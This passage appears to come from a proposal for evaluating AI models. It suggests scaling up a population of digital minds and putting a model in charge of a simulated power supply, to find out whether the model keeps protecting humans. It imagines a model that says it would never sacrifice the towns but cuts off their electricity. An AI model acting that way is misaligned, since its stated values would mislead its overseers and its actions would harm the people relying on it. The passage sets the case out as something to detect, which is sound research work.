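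Researchers should also increase the number of digital minds step by step, from a thousand to 10¹⁵, to see whether a model that protects humans at one population size stops protecting them at another. A more realistic version would put the model in charge of a simulated power supply that serves both towns and digital minds. This test could reveal behavior that a questionnaire would miss, such as a model writing that it would never sacrifice the towns but cutting off their electricity as the digital population grows.
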